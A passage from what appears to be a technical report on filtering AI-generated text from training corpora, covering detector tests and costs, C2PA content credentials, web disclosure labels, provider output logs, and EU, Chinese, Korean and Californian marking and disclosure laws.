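In very small tests, on 36 artificial corpora of 20 documents each, the score's rank correlation with the share of synthetic text was 0.93, but vocabulary variety alone reached 0.97. The synthetic text came from repetitive handwritten templates, which are much easier to spot than chatbot prose. The more useful finding is that the false-positive rate depends heavily on which documents are used to set the cutoff. When Myakala and colleagues set a cutoff for 5% false positives on the same 15 documents that defined normal text, it flagged 21% of clean encyclopedic, legal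 and clinical samples. When they used a separate pool of 100 clean documents, the rate stayed between 4.4% and 6.7% in all six domains.

They also tested whether removing the most suspicious batches helps a model learn. They hid eight invented facts in a collection that was 70% contamination, split it into 37 batches and fine-tuned a small model on what remained after each round of removal. Before any removal, the model recalled all eight facts with template contamination and seven with model-written contamination. The contamination had not harmed recall, probably because training repeated the few documents so often that the model memorised them. Recall changed only when the team removed 75% of the batches, which was more than the contaminated share and meant discarding some of the facts themselves. It then fell to six facts with template contamination and five with model-written contamination.

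The experiment cannot show whether pruning helps, but it illustrates the danger of pruning too much. Removing the top-scoring 30% of a corpus that is 20% synthetic is certain to delete human text. Before deleting anything, a builder can use the Rogan–Gladen correction, as in the web estimates, to set a rough limit on how much to remove.

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, avoids the question of authorship and filters for repetition. At each word in a document, the method finds the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared earlier. In "the pipe froze and the pipe burst", the run starting at the second "the" is three words long, because "the pipe" has already occurred. Long runs mean repetitive text. For a document of n words whose run lengths add up to L, the score is

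H = n × log₂(n) / L

and higher values mean more varied text. Mitchell fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own output for six generations, keeping half of the 80 documents each time. Keeping the highest-scoring half instead of a random half left the last generation with 42% more distinct three-word phrases, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition.

The filter helped only with variety. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 73% to about 65% with or without the filter, and it made no difference on two other benchmarks. The experiment also contained no human text, so it did not test how well the score separates human pages from synthetic ones. The filter would keep a varied chatbot article and might remove a repetitive legal contract written by a person. That may be acceptable to a builder mainly worried about lost variety.

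### Whether ordinary quality filters help

Every web corpus already goes through quality filters, which could remove synthetic text as a side effect. The gibberish maze pages in *Anti-AI in the Wild* offer a partial test. The reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of them and 8.7% of raw Common Crawl pages. The pipeline keeps only English pages, which made up 28% of the raw pages, so it kept roughly 31% of those in English. An ordinary English page was thus about ten times as likely to be kept as a gibberish page.

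The filters removed far less of another maze, built by a blogger, and 69.1% of its pages survived. When the team rebuilt the blogger's page layout and filled it with their own meaningless text, 91.9% of the pages survived. Survival fell to 16.4% when they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs. The text was equally meaningless in both versions, so the filters were responding to its format.

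Chatbots format their text correctly, and the closest match to such text in the study comes from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers fluent prose with deliberate errors. The FineWeb pipeline kept 13.0% of this text. The quality classifier from DCLM, another public corpus, approved 42.6% of it, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) mentions a likely reason, which is that the builders of DCLM trained the classifier with model-written instruction data as examples of good text and ordinary web pages as examples of bad text. A classifier trained this way may well learn to favor chatbot prose.

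The ratio of those approval rates is 3.8. If the same ratio held for all synthetic text, filtering would turn a crawl with 10% contamination into a corpus with 30%. The true effect is probably smaller, because Poison Fountain's output reads like technical documentation, which quality classifiers tend to score highly, while many chatbot pages are thin advertising. On the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which rates educational value, Poison Fountain text scored only slightly above the finished FineWeb corpus, at 1.21 against 1.14. Rule-based filters do not solve the problem. Every site in *DeGenTWeb*'s sample had supplied 15 pages that passed the quality rules of Dolma, another training corpus, yet 20.9% of the sites first archived in early 2026 were mostly machine-written.

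### What developers report doing

Recent technical reports describe their web filters in some detail, and these filters concern quality. *Olmo 3* lists filters for addresses, length, symbols, repetition and language in Common Crawl. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), whose web data runs to October 2025, adds a safety classifier, removes advertisements and menus line by line, and scores each document on qualities such as factual accuracy, coherence and information density. The *Beam Model Technical Report* starts from 245 billion raw pages, separates technical subjects early and then applies deduplication, rules and classifiers suited to each subject.

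None of these filters tests whether a person wrote the page. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* also lists large-scale synthetic data as one of its four main sources, so its developers clearly do not regard model-written text as harmful in itself. Developers may do more than they publish, and a score for factual accuracy could remove some bad chatbot pages. But a developer who follows these published recipes would keep most of the fluent synthetic text in a crawl.

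### What screening would cost

Cost is one possible reason for the omission. Published timings and prices allow a rough estimate of the cost of filtering a trillion tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per page and four tokens for every three words. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) timed Binoculars on a single workstation graphics card. *IdeaLens* (2026) gives the running cost of ProseLens, a detector trained on whole documents.

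| Method | Published figure | Estimate per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell's repetition score | Under 10 milliseconds per 1,500 words | Under 1,400 processor-hours |
| Binoculars, one workstation card | 0.234 seconds per text | About 65,000 card-hours |
| Binoculars, rented data-centre chip | About $300 per 1.5 million pages | About $200,000 |
| ProseLens | $0.0005 per 1,049 words | About $360,000 |
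| Pangram's commercial detector | Over $100,000 per 1.5 million pages | Over $67 million |
| *SynthSentry*'s three models, one processor core | 3,700 to 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens | 3.7 to 7 million processor-hours |

The *SynthSentry* figure is an upper limit because the team scored one document at a time without a GPU. The Pangram figure is based on what the *DeGenTWeb* team paid, and a large customer would presumably negotiate a lower price.

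Running Binoculars on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would cost about $3 million, which is small compared with the cost of the training run. A model uses about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. The two 7-billion-parameter models in Binoculars would therefore use about 1.2% of the computation needed to train a 400-billion-parameter model on the same text. A classifier the size of ModernBERT would use about 0.01%.

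The order of the filters matters more than these percentages suggest. A builder would run the detector last, because applying Binoculars to all 245 billion raw pages in the Beam collection would cost about $49 million, much of it spent on pages that a length rule would have discarded for almost nothing.

The harder trade-off is between price and catch rate. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67 of the new Wix sites that Binoculars missed, but it cost more than 300 times as much. A corpus builder could run Binoculars on the whole corpus and Pangram on a random sample of the pages that remain. At the price reported in *DeGenTWeb*, checking 50,000 pages with Pangram would cost about $3,300. That sample would be large enough to estimate how much AI-generated text remains and identify which kinds of site it comes from.

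## Provenance records: signed metadata, disclosure tags and output logs

A provenance record is information about who or what made a text and when, kept with the text or separately. It would remove the need to infer authorship from wording, as detectors do. A publisher can attach a record to a page, a corpus builder can publish one for a whole dataset, and a model provider can log everything its models write.

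### How a Content Credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, publishes Content Credentials, the main format for signed records. Each record consists of assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025).

Suppose a newspaper's publishing software signs an article. It first writes assertions, which are statements about the article. One required assertion lists actions such as "created" or "edited". Another contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash is 32 bytes long however long the article is, and changing one comma produces a completely different hash. The software then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.

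A certificate links the matching public key to the signer. A certificate authority vouches for it, much as one does for a secure website. A time-stamp from a trusted outside service shows that the signed article existed at a given moment and lets people check the record after the certificate expires.

To check the article, a program recomputes the hash, tests the signature with the public key and traces the certificate back to an authority. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists the possible results. "Valid" means that neither the record nor the article has changed since signing. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers. If the program finds no record, either the article never had one or it was removed.

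A trusted result is strong evidence that the article is unchanged but much weaker evidence about who wrote it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), stresses that a validated record does not prove the content true and that readers must still decide how far to trust the signer. If a reporter pastes in a chatbot's answer and presents it as original work, the software will sign a false statement and the check will succeed.

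Software records AI involvement with a "digital source type", a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives these values:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made the whole item |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model corrected, enhanced or added to the item |
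| compositeSynthetic | The item combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated |
| humanEdits | A person did the work |

The value applies to a single action, so a record can show that a person wrote a draft and a model then edited it. It can also identify the paragraphs that the model changed, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). A detector can only estimate this from the wording. But the software can only record what happens inside it, and people often write with a chatbot in one window and a text editor in another.

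### Signing text

C2PA designed its format for files such as photographs, which have room for metadata. In January 2026, Young and colleagues still described signed metadata as an option only for text in structured files such as Office documents and PDFs. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, published the same month, added support for plain text. Version 2.4 has three methods for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all three.

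| Method | Where the record goes | What breaks the match |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | In the page's head section, or in a separate file linked from there | Any change to the page's stored bytes outside an embedded record |
| Structured text, such as Markdown or program code | In a comment or a header block | Any change to the file's bytes outside the record |
| Plain text | In invisible characters after the visible text | Almost any change to the visible text |

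The plain-text method uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, invisible characters intended to select a form of the character before them. A byte has 256 possible values, so software can encode each byte of a record as one selector. An example record in the version 2.3 specification (C2PA, 2026) is 4,213 bytes long. In plain text it would become 4,213 invisible characters, while a 500-word article has about 3,000 visible ones.

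Copying the whole article also copies the record, as long as every program involved keeps the invisible characters. A paragraph copied from the middle has no record. A copy of the last paragraph may include the record, but the hash will not match because it covers the full article. If someone pastes two signed texts into one document, a checker finds two records and reports an error. The hash still matches if the same letter is encoded differently, such as "é" stored as one character or two, but not if straight quotation marks are replaced with curly ones.

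The specification reserves this method for cases where nothing else is feasible, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a discussion paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method violates the standard's rules for variation selectors, though they concede that it is unlikely to disrupt search or the display of text. Corpus builders have another reason to delete these characters, because a model would otherwise train on thousands of meaningless tokens at the end of each signed article.

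### A signed article in a crawl

The newspaper would more likely use the HTML method, and its record could become invalid before any crawler reads the page. Many sites deliver pages through a network of servers that may strip spaces or rewrite quotation marks to save bandwidth. Another software library, writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, treats any such rewriting as a change to the content, so the hash no longer matches. A page assembled with different adverts or links for each visitor would need a new signature each time.

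If the page arrives intact, Common Crawl's copy includes any record embedded in the head. The specification's preferred method, however, is to link to a separate file. The archive then holds the link but not necessarily the record, which a corpus builder may have to fetch from the newspaper's server months or years later.

The builder then runs a program that extracts the headline and paragraphs and discards the head section, including the record. Saving the record separately would not be enough, because its hash covers the HTML and cannot match the extracted text. A plain-text record at the end of the article might get through extraction, but its hash probably wouldn't match either, because the program also changes spacing and drops captions.

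The builder can avoid this by checking the record in the archived HTML before extraction and storing the result beside the document. FineWeb already keeps a capture time and a language score for each page, so a corpus could easily hold one more field. If the original page has lost its embedded record, C2PA's back-up is to use a watermark or fingerprint to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere.

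A corpus builder who wants to exclude synthetic text can accept a weaker check than a journalist would. If a signed record labels an article as AI-generated but the hash no longer matches because a server removed some spaces, the article is still probably AI-generated. A mismatch is more serious when the record labels the article as human-written, because someone may have moved the record from a human-written article to a synthetic one.

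For now, a builder would probably find few records to check. C2PA opened its conformance programme, which tests whether products follow the standard, in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA had more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates by July. These are counts of products and organisations, most of which may never sign a web page. Anyone with a recent crawl could measure adoption for text directly by counting the HTML tags that indicate a record.

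### Unsigned labels for web pages

A simple label is easier to add than a signed record. A site owner needs no certificate to add one and can rearrange the page without invalidating it. Several proposals would standardize such labels.

*AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2025) proposed adding an AI-Disclosure line to the HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with each page. Browsers and crawlers could read this line to check whether the response contains AI-generated or AI-assisted content. David Weekly, a technologist, proposed an HTML attribute that labels individual parts of a page as "none", "ai-assisted", "ai-generated" or "autonomous". A newspaper could use it to mark an article as human-written and the summary beside it as AI-generated. According to Search Engine Journal, Weekly cited more than 42 people who had asked for a way to label parts of a page while discussing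 an earlier proposal for a page-level tag.

| Proposal | What it labels | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Disclosure header | A whole server response | The first draft expired in November 2025, and a second version existed by April 2026 |
| Page-level tag | A whole page | Proposed to WHATWG, the group that maintains the HTML standard |
| HTML attribute | Any part of a page | Under discussion in a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) |

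None of these is a standard. Abaris submitted the header to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual, and no working group there has adopted either version. Abaris and Weekly have since begun working together, according to W3C minutes (2026). Their community group scheduled its first public meeting for May 2026 and was still comparing mechanisms in June. Such groups do not necessarily represent the views of W3C's members.

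The IETF has made more progress on a different kind of label. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), a working-group draft intended to become a standard, describes how a site can attach its preferences about AI use to its pages. Those preferences concern permission rather than origin, so a site could permit training on pages that a chatbot wrote.

Text extraction also removes all these labels, so a builder would have to read them before extracting the text. Weekly's attribute would be the most useful for filtering, because a builder could delete an AI-generated sidebar and keep the article.

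### Records for whole datasets

Other records describe a dataset as a whole. In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's files, structure, source and licence. The same year, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards for recording where a dataset came from, how its makers collected it and what others may do with it.

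These records work well when one organisation made or bought all the data. For a web corpus, they can list the crawls, dates and filters, but not the authors, whom the builder knows nothing about. The plumbing firm's chatbot-written page would appear only as part of a Common Crawl snapshot. A builder can still make the record more useful by including the detector, its version, its cutoff and an estimate of how much AI-generated text remains. Later users could then judge whether the filter was already out of date when the builder applied it.

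Dataset records are also a good way to keep track of text that someone generated on purpose. If a developer publishes a million model-written stories and another developer merges them into a larger collection without the description, labelled synthetic text becomes unlabelled contamination. Metadata is often lost this way. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that on popular hosting sites, licences were missing more than 70% of the time and error rates were above 50%. A note that some documents are synthetic is unlikely to be preserved more reliably than a licence.

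### Checking text against a provider's log

A provider can also identify its models' text without attaching anything to it, by storing every response. When someone submits a text, the provider searches for the most similar stored response and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a cutoff. Removing all the text's formatting and metadata doesn't affect the search.

Krishna and colleagues tested output logs in 2023 as a defence against paraphrasing. They built a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, which cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6% at a 1% false positive rate. When they searched for the paraphrased passages in a log of 15 million model outputs, they caught between 80% and 97% of them at the same false positive rate, depending on the setting. The search works because a paraphrased passage keeps most of its meaning and much of its unusual vocabulary.

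A real log would be far larger than the experiment's 15 million responses, which a service answering 2 billion prompts a day would produce in about 11 minutes. A larger log is more likely to contain a response that resembles a given human text. After 18 hours, the service's log would be 100 times larger than the experiment's and, if chance matches were independent, would match 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, of human texts at the same cutoff. Real matches are not independent, so 63% is probably too high, but the provider would still need a stricter cutoff and would miss more paraphrased text. Responses published word for word would remain easy to find, because long identical passages rarely arise by chance.

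At 2 kilobytes per response, the service would generate about 4 terabytes of text a day, or 1.5 petabytes a year. A large provider can afford to store that, but searching the log for matches to billions of crawled pages would cost more than storing it.

The log can also match text that a person wrote. If the plumber asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a 400-word article, the log stores the whole corrected article, so the published version matches it even though the model changed only a few letters. A provider could avoid this by comparing each response with its prompt and logging only the new passages.

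Privacy is the strongest argument against logs. Responses contain medical questions, business plans and legal advice, and some customers pay for a service that keeps no copies. Storing mathematical summaries instead would help, but researchers have reconstructed text from such summaries. Even if a search returns only yes or no, a manager could submit an employee's letter of complaint to find out whether the employee used a chatbot. A provider could limit this by accepting only texts that are already public.

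Rival developers would also have to trust each other, as they would with watermark detectors. To address this, each provider could search its log for the pages in a public crawl and publish the addresses of those that match. A corpus builder could then remove those pages without revealing what else it was collecting. But the list would expose site owners who had published a chatbot's answers, including those who had presented them as their own work.

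Unlike a watermark, a log can cover text already online. If a provider still holds conversations from 2023, it can search them for pages that people published that year. But neither method helps with an open-weight model on someone's own computer, because no provider sees what it writes.

### Who gains from a label

In an exchange with Weekly in January 2026, Fabien Gandon, a researcher at the French institute Inria, asked what would motivate publishers to disclose AI use, apart from EU regulation. The question is hard because most of the benefit goes to other people. An "AI-generated" label helps readers and corpus builders, but a plumbing firm that adds one gets nothing and may lose customers who distrust chatbot advice. The main exception is model providers, which train on web text themselves and so have a reason to label their own models' output.

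If developers pay for human writing or give it extra weight, a content farm earns more by falsely labeling its pages as human-written. Lying is riskier with a signed label than an unsigned one, because the signature ties the claim to a certificate that an authority can revoke. But someone first has to discover the lie, and the wording alone may not prove that AI wrote the text.

Some publishers could gain by labelling human writing as AI-generated. A newspaper that objects to AI training can ask crawlers to stay away, but they may ignore the request. If developers routinely delete pages with an AI label, the newspaper could add that label and developers would exclude its articles in their own interest, though readers and search engines may see the label too. Young and colleagues also warn of "reversal" attacks, in which someone alters the signals on another person's work to make authentic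 content look synthetic, or vice versa.

A corpus builder can usually act on an "AI-generated" label, because few people have a reason to fake one and a mistake loses only one page. A "human" label is much less trustworthy unless someone has checked it.

A missing label is weak evidence of whether a page is synthetic. Suppose 35% of new pages are synthetic and a fifth of those are honestly labelled. After the corpus builder removes the labelled pages, 0.28 / 0.93, or about 30%, of the rest are still synthetic. Even if 80% of synthetic pages had labels, the share would be 0.07 / 0.72, or nearly 10%. C2PA's advice on missing records is inconsistent. Its deployment guidance recommends treating such content cautiously, while its explainer warns against judging an item solely by whether it has a record. For web text, the explainer is right, because almost everything people have written online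 has no record.

### Certifying human text

Some organisations label human writing instead. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling and grammar checks, and the Guild lists the certified books in a public database. The Guild relies on the author's word, backed by a licence agreement and the risk of public embarrassment.

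Software can provide stronger evidence by recording every edit as someone writes, as Dycke and colleagues did. A log with hours of false starts and revisions is hard to fake by hand. But a writer can retype a chatbot's answer, a program could imitate the pauses and corrections, and many writers would refuse to share such a detailed record.

A builder who accepts only pages certified as human-written discards unlabeled pages instead of keeping them. Suppose again that 35% of new pages are synthetic. If 10% of human pages have a certificate and 2% of synthetic pages have a false one, the certified pages are 0.007 / 0.072, or nearly 10%, synthetic. Removing pages labeled as synthetic gives the same contamination if 80% of synthetic pages have honest labels, but it keeps 72% of all pages, while certification keeps 7.2%. Cutting false certificates to 0.2% of synthetic pages would lower contamination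 to about 1% and leave slightly less text.

A corpus that small would be of little use for pre-training, but it could supply held-out test text, for which a few thousand well-checked documents may be enough. A developer could commission those documents and pay for the logging instead of relying on strangers to label their work honestly.

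## Laws that require AI text to be marked or training data to be disclosed

Publishers gain little from labelling their own AI text, so lawmakers have begun to require marks, mostly from the companies whose systems generate it.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must act | Covers text? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Providers of generative AI systems | Yes | EU AI Office and national authorities |
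| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | 2 August 2026 | Organisations that publish AI text | Only some text on matters of public interest | Mainly national authorities |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services, online platforms and users | Yes | Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Companies offering generative AI | Yes | Ministry of Science and ICT |
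| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users | No | Attorney General, city and county lawyers |

### The EU duty to mark output

Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it under their own name. They must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Nine days before the duty took effect, the EU published an amendment that gave providers of systems already on the market four more months to comply (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). That grace period ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

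The duty exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these exceptions. The guidelines are non-binding. The Commission approved their content in July, but they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language. *EU AI Act Update*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, lists short outputs, source code and AI translations among the exceptions.

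These exceptions make more sense for readers than for corpus builders. An article translated by a chatbot keeps its author's meaning, so it hardly deceives readers, but the wording is the chatbot's. A translation may still carry a mark, as Claude's do. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them. A corpus builder therefore cannot assume that the marked text is exactly the text that the law required to be marked.

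### What the Code of Practice requires for text

The Act lets providers choose which technique to use. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) offers them a voluntary way to comply. Signatories must put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Bontcheva defended that threshold by arguing that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts.

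Text in a structured file, such as a PDF, a Word document or an HTML page, also needs digitally signed metadata. If the plumber asks a chatbot to export a finished web page, the file should carry both the watermark and the metadata, but an answer copied into website software keeps only the watermark. Signatories must prohibit customers from deliberately removing the metadata, but the code only encourages those that run platforms or search engines to preserve it.

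When the metadata does reach a crawl, it is more useful than the watermark. Anyone with standard software can read it, while reading the watermark requires access to the provider's detector. The metadata must also record whether AI generated or altered the content, and the code encourages signatories to include the company, the system and the time of generation. A developer fine-tuning a model could use the company's name to exclude text from closely related models.

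The code requires signatories to measure their detectors' error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, but it sets no minimum catch rate or other target. Under the code, a marking method counts as effective when people can access and understand the detection result, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that no quantitative metric applies to this requirement.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers, according to the European Commission. The list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, three Chinese developers of open-weight models. Companies that offer AI systems in the EU without signing are still bound by the Act and must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. Under the amended Act, signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

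The Commission's AI Office polices most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities handle most of the rest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). No authority appears to have fined a provider over unmarked text yet, but the deadlines passed only recently.

### Open-weight models and foreign websites

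Free and open-source AI systems have no general exemption from Article 50. But the duty falls on providers of *systems*, and a set of downloadable parameters is a model. Model developers therefore have no legal duty to build in a watermark unless they also offer a system, such as a chatbot. The code encourages them to build one in anyway, and they may sign it to help the companies that use their models.

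A business that builds a chatbot around a downloaded model and offers it under its own name becomes a provider. The European Commission also considers an organisation a provider if it develops an interactive system in-house and uses it only internally. A European content farm that built its own writing tool would therefore probably have to mark its output. This would be hard to enforce, because an authority would first have to show that the unmarked pages came from a model.

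The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, but incidental or unforeseeable use is not enough on its own. A tool sold only in Brazil does not necessarily need a watermark just because someone in Portugal reads a page written with it, although a crawler will still collect that page. Providers can limit marking by region, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to restrict the watermark to one region, and it is still looking at alternatives.

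### Visible labels on published text

Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems professionally. They must disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

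Most chatbot-written marketing pages probably fall outside this rule, and a newspaper can avoid the label by having an editor review each article. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must document their review procedures but need not record each review. The final code dropped a shared classification that would have separated fully AI-generated text from AI-assisted text, though it offers optional icons for the two cases. Corpus builders can't assume that an unlabelled news article was written by a human, because the exemption depends on editorial responsibility and not on who wrote the text.

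### Public summaries of training content

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content used for training. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to fine providers in August 2026.

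The Commission's template asks for the following details about crawled and synthetic data:

| Topic | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| Crawled data | The crawlers used, the collection period, the kinds of content and the largest domains |
| Public datasets | The names of large datasets, with links where available |
| Synthetic data | Whether the provider made such data for training, and which models generated it |

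For crawled data, large companies list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The collection dates show whether a crawl continued after ChatGPT's release, and a researcher could run a detector over the listed sites. The detector check would probably understate contamination, because Visokay and colleagues found synthetic text most common on the least-linked domains, which are unlikely to be among the largest.

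The template's question about synthetic data covers only text that a provider deliberately generated or had others generate. A developer could answer "none" even if chatbots wrote a third of the pages in its training crawl. The template has no field for estimated contamination or for any detector used to reduce it. Providers are asked to name the models that generated their synthetic data, which can help someone who wants to fine-tune the resulting model, because hidden traits pass most readily between closely related models.

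California has a comparable disclosure law, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. Developers must post documentation about their training data, including when they collected it and whether they used synthetic data generation. This disclosure also concerns deliberate use, so it doesn't show whether a crawl picked up AI-generated text.

### China's visible and embedded labels

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are stored in a file's metadata. For text, an AI service can put a written notice or symbol at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between, or show the notice in the interface around the text. A national standard requires written notices to include both a term for AI and a term for generation or synthesis.

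A notice inside the text is unusually easy for a corpus builder to find, because a simple word search works even after text extraction. A notice displayed beside a chatbot's answer is lost when someone copies only the answer. The implicit label must identify the content as synthetic and include the provider's name or code and a content number, but it can only be stored in a file. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

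Services may also supply content without a visible label if a user requests it, but they must first explain the user's duty to label it and then keep a log for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform must declare it.

The measures go further than EU law by requiring platforms to help detect AI-generated content. A platform must check uploaded files for implicit labels and, if it finds one, tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the uploader declares AI use, it must mark the content as possibly AI-generated. If it detects only traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. In the EU, platforms that only pass on other people's content have no such duty, though the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks.

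A corpus builder could treat the three Chinese labels as different levels of confidence that a text is AI-generated. But Common Crawl cannot reach much of the content on Chinese platforms because it is behind logins or inside apps. The measures also apply only to online services in China, so they don't cover a developer in another country who runs a downloaded Chinese model. A user who posts that model's text within China must still declare it. The Cyberspace Administration has targeted missing labels in its clean-up campaigns and penalised accounts that posted unlabelled AI content.

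### California leaves text out

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. These requirements don't cover text. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg described Claude's text watermark as a response to new rules in Europe and California, but only the European rules require one.

California's law shows how legislators could regulate open-weight models. From January 2027, websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generative system that fails to add the required disclosures. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and every day counts as a separate violation. If this rule covered text, it would affect hosts such as Hugging Face, but it would not stop someone from removing the watermarking code after downloading a model.

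South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer generative AI to indicate that its output, including text, is AI-generated. The act does not prescribe a single machine-readable format, so corpus builders have no one mark to search for. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

### How much filtering these laws make possible

The European Commission says Article 50 aims to reduce deception, manipulation and fraud, and to help people make informed decisions. A law can achieve this even if some AI text goes unmarked, because a reader who doubts an article can have it checked. Corpus builders have to check billions of pages, and they cannot tell from a missing mark whether AI wrote a page.

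Under the earlier assumptions about watermarking, a builder with access to every detector would remove about 27% of new synthetic pages. If 35% of new pages were synthetic, contamination would fall to about 28%. If stricter enforcement meant that 90% of synthetic pages came from watermarking services, rather than half, contamination would still be about 22%. Most of the remaining synthetic pages would be heavily edited or have watermarks that the detectors missed.

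### Whether providers should have to share detection

Even this modest improvement depends on who can use the detectors. The code requires signatories to offer free detection but lets them restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need. Bontcheva and colleagues name much the same groups that Anthropic admits to its detector, though their list is open-ended. A university assembling a public corpus would probably qualify as a researcher, but a start-up training a commercial model might not.

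By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can adopt a common method for sending queries, run a joint detector, or add a public "signpost" that identifies the right detector for a piece of content. A signpost would help a corpus builder most, because the builder would know from the signpost alone that AI was involved. Plain text has no obvious place for one, though, and signatories may choose another option.

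The main argument for compulsory access is fairness, because a large provider can remove its own model's text from a crawl, while smaller developers can't remove that text from theirs. The code already reduces the confidentiality risk by forbidding signatories to keep copies of submitted text and generally limiting its use to detection, but developers who submit text would still have to trust a competitor to comply.

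Security is the strongest reason to refuse unlimited access to a watermark detector. Someone with that access could edit a text and resubmit it until the watermark disappeared, or work out how to forge one. The code encourages limits on the number of queries to prevent this, but a limit low enough to work would also block a scan of a billion pages. Wider access would also bring more false accusations, since a teacher may treat a score as proof when a corpus builder would use it only to discard a page. A rival could also use the detector to find a competitor's output and train on it.

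Lawmakers could avoid some of these problems by requiring providers to scan public crawls themselves or let an independent body do it. Whoever runs the scan could give approved corpus builders a score for each page. An attacker could then test a change only by publishing it and waiting about a month for the next crawl. Approval rules and contracts would give site owners some protection from public exposure, but would not reliably stop a rival from misusing the scores.

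This narrower duty is easier to justify than open access to every detector, and its main benefit may be better measurement. If outside researchers also received the results, they could measure how often statistical detectors miss AI-generated pages on the live web. For now, only a provider scanning with its own key can do that.

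## Relying on dates and trusted sources instead of inspecting text

Most corpus builders cannot read providers' watermarks and do not know how often statistical detectors miss synthetic pages. They can instead select text by date or source, without judging each text individually. They can keep only text archived before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, or also accept newer text, but only from sources where people presumably still do the writing.

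### Text archived before ChatGPT

People often compare text written before chatbots to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear test, in July 1945, the air they used carried traces of radioactive fallout. Engineers therefore built very sensitive radiation detectors with steel salvaged from ships that had sunk before the test. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming named a website after this steel and listed collections there that predate chatbots. They include a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books and the open-source code that GitHub stored in an Arctic mine in 2020.

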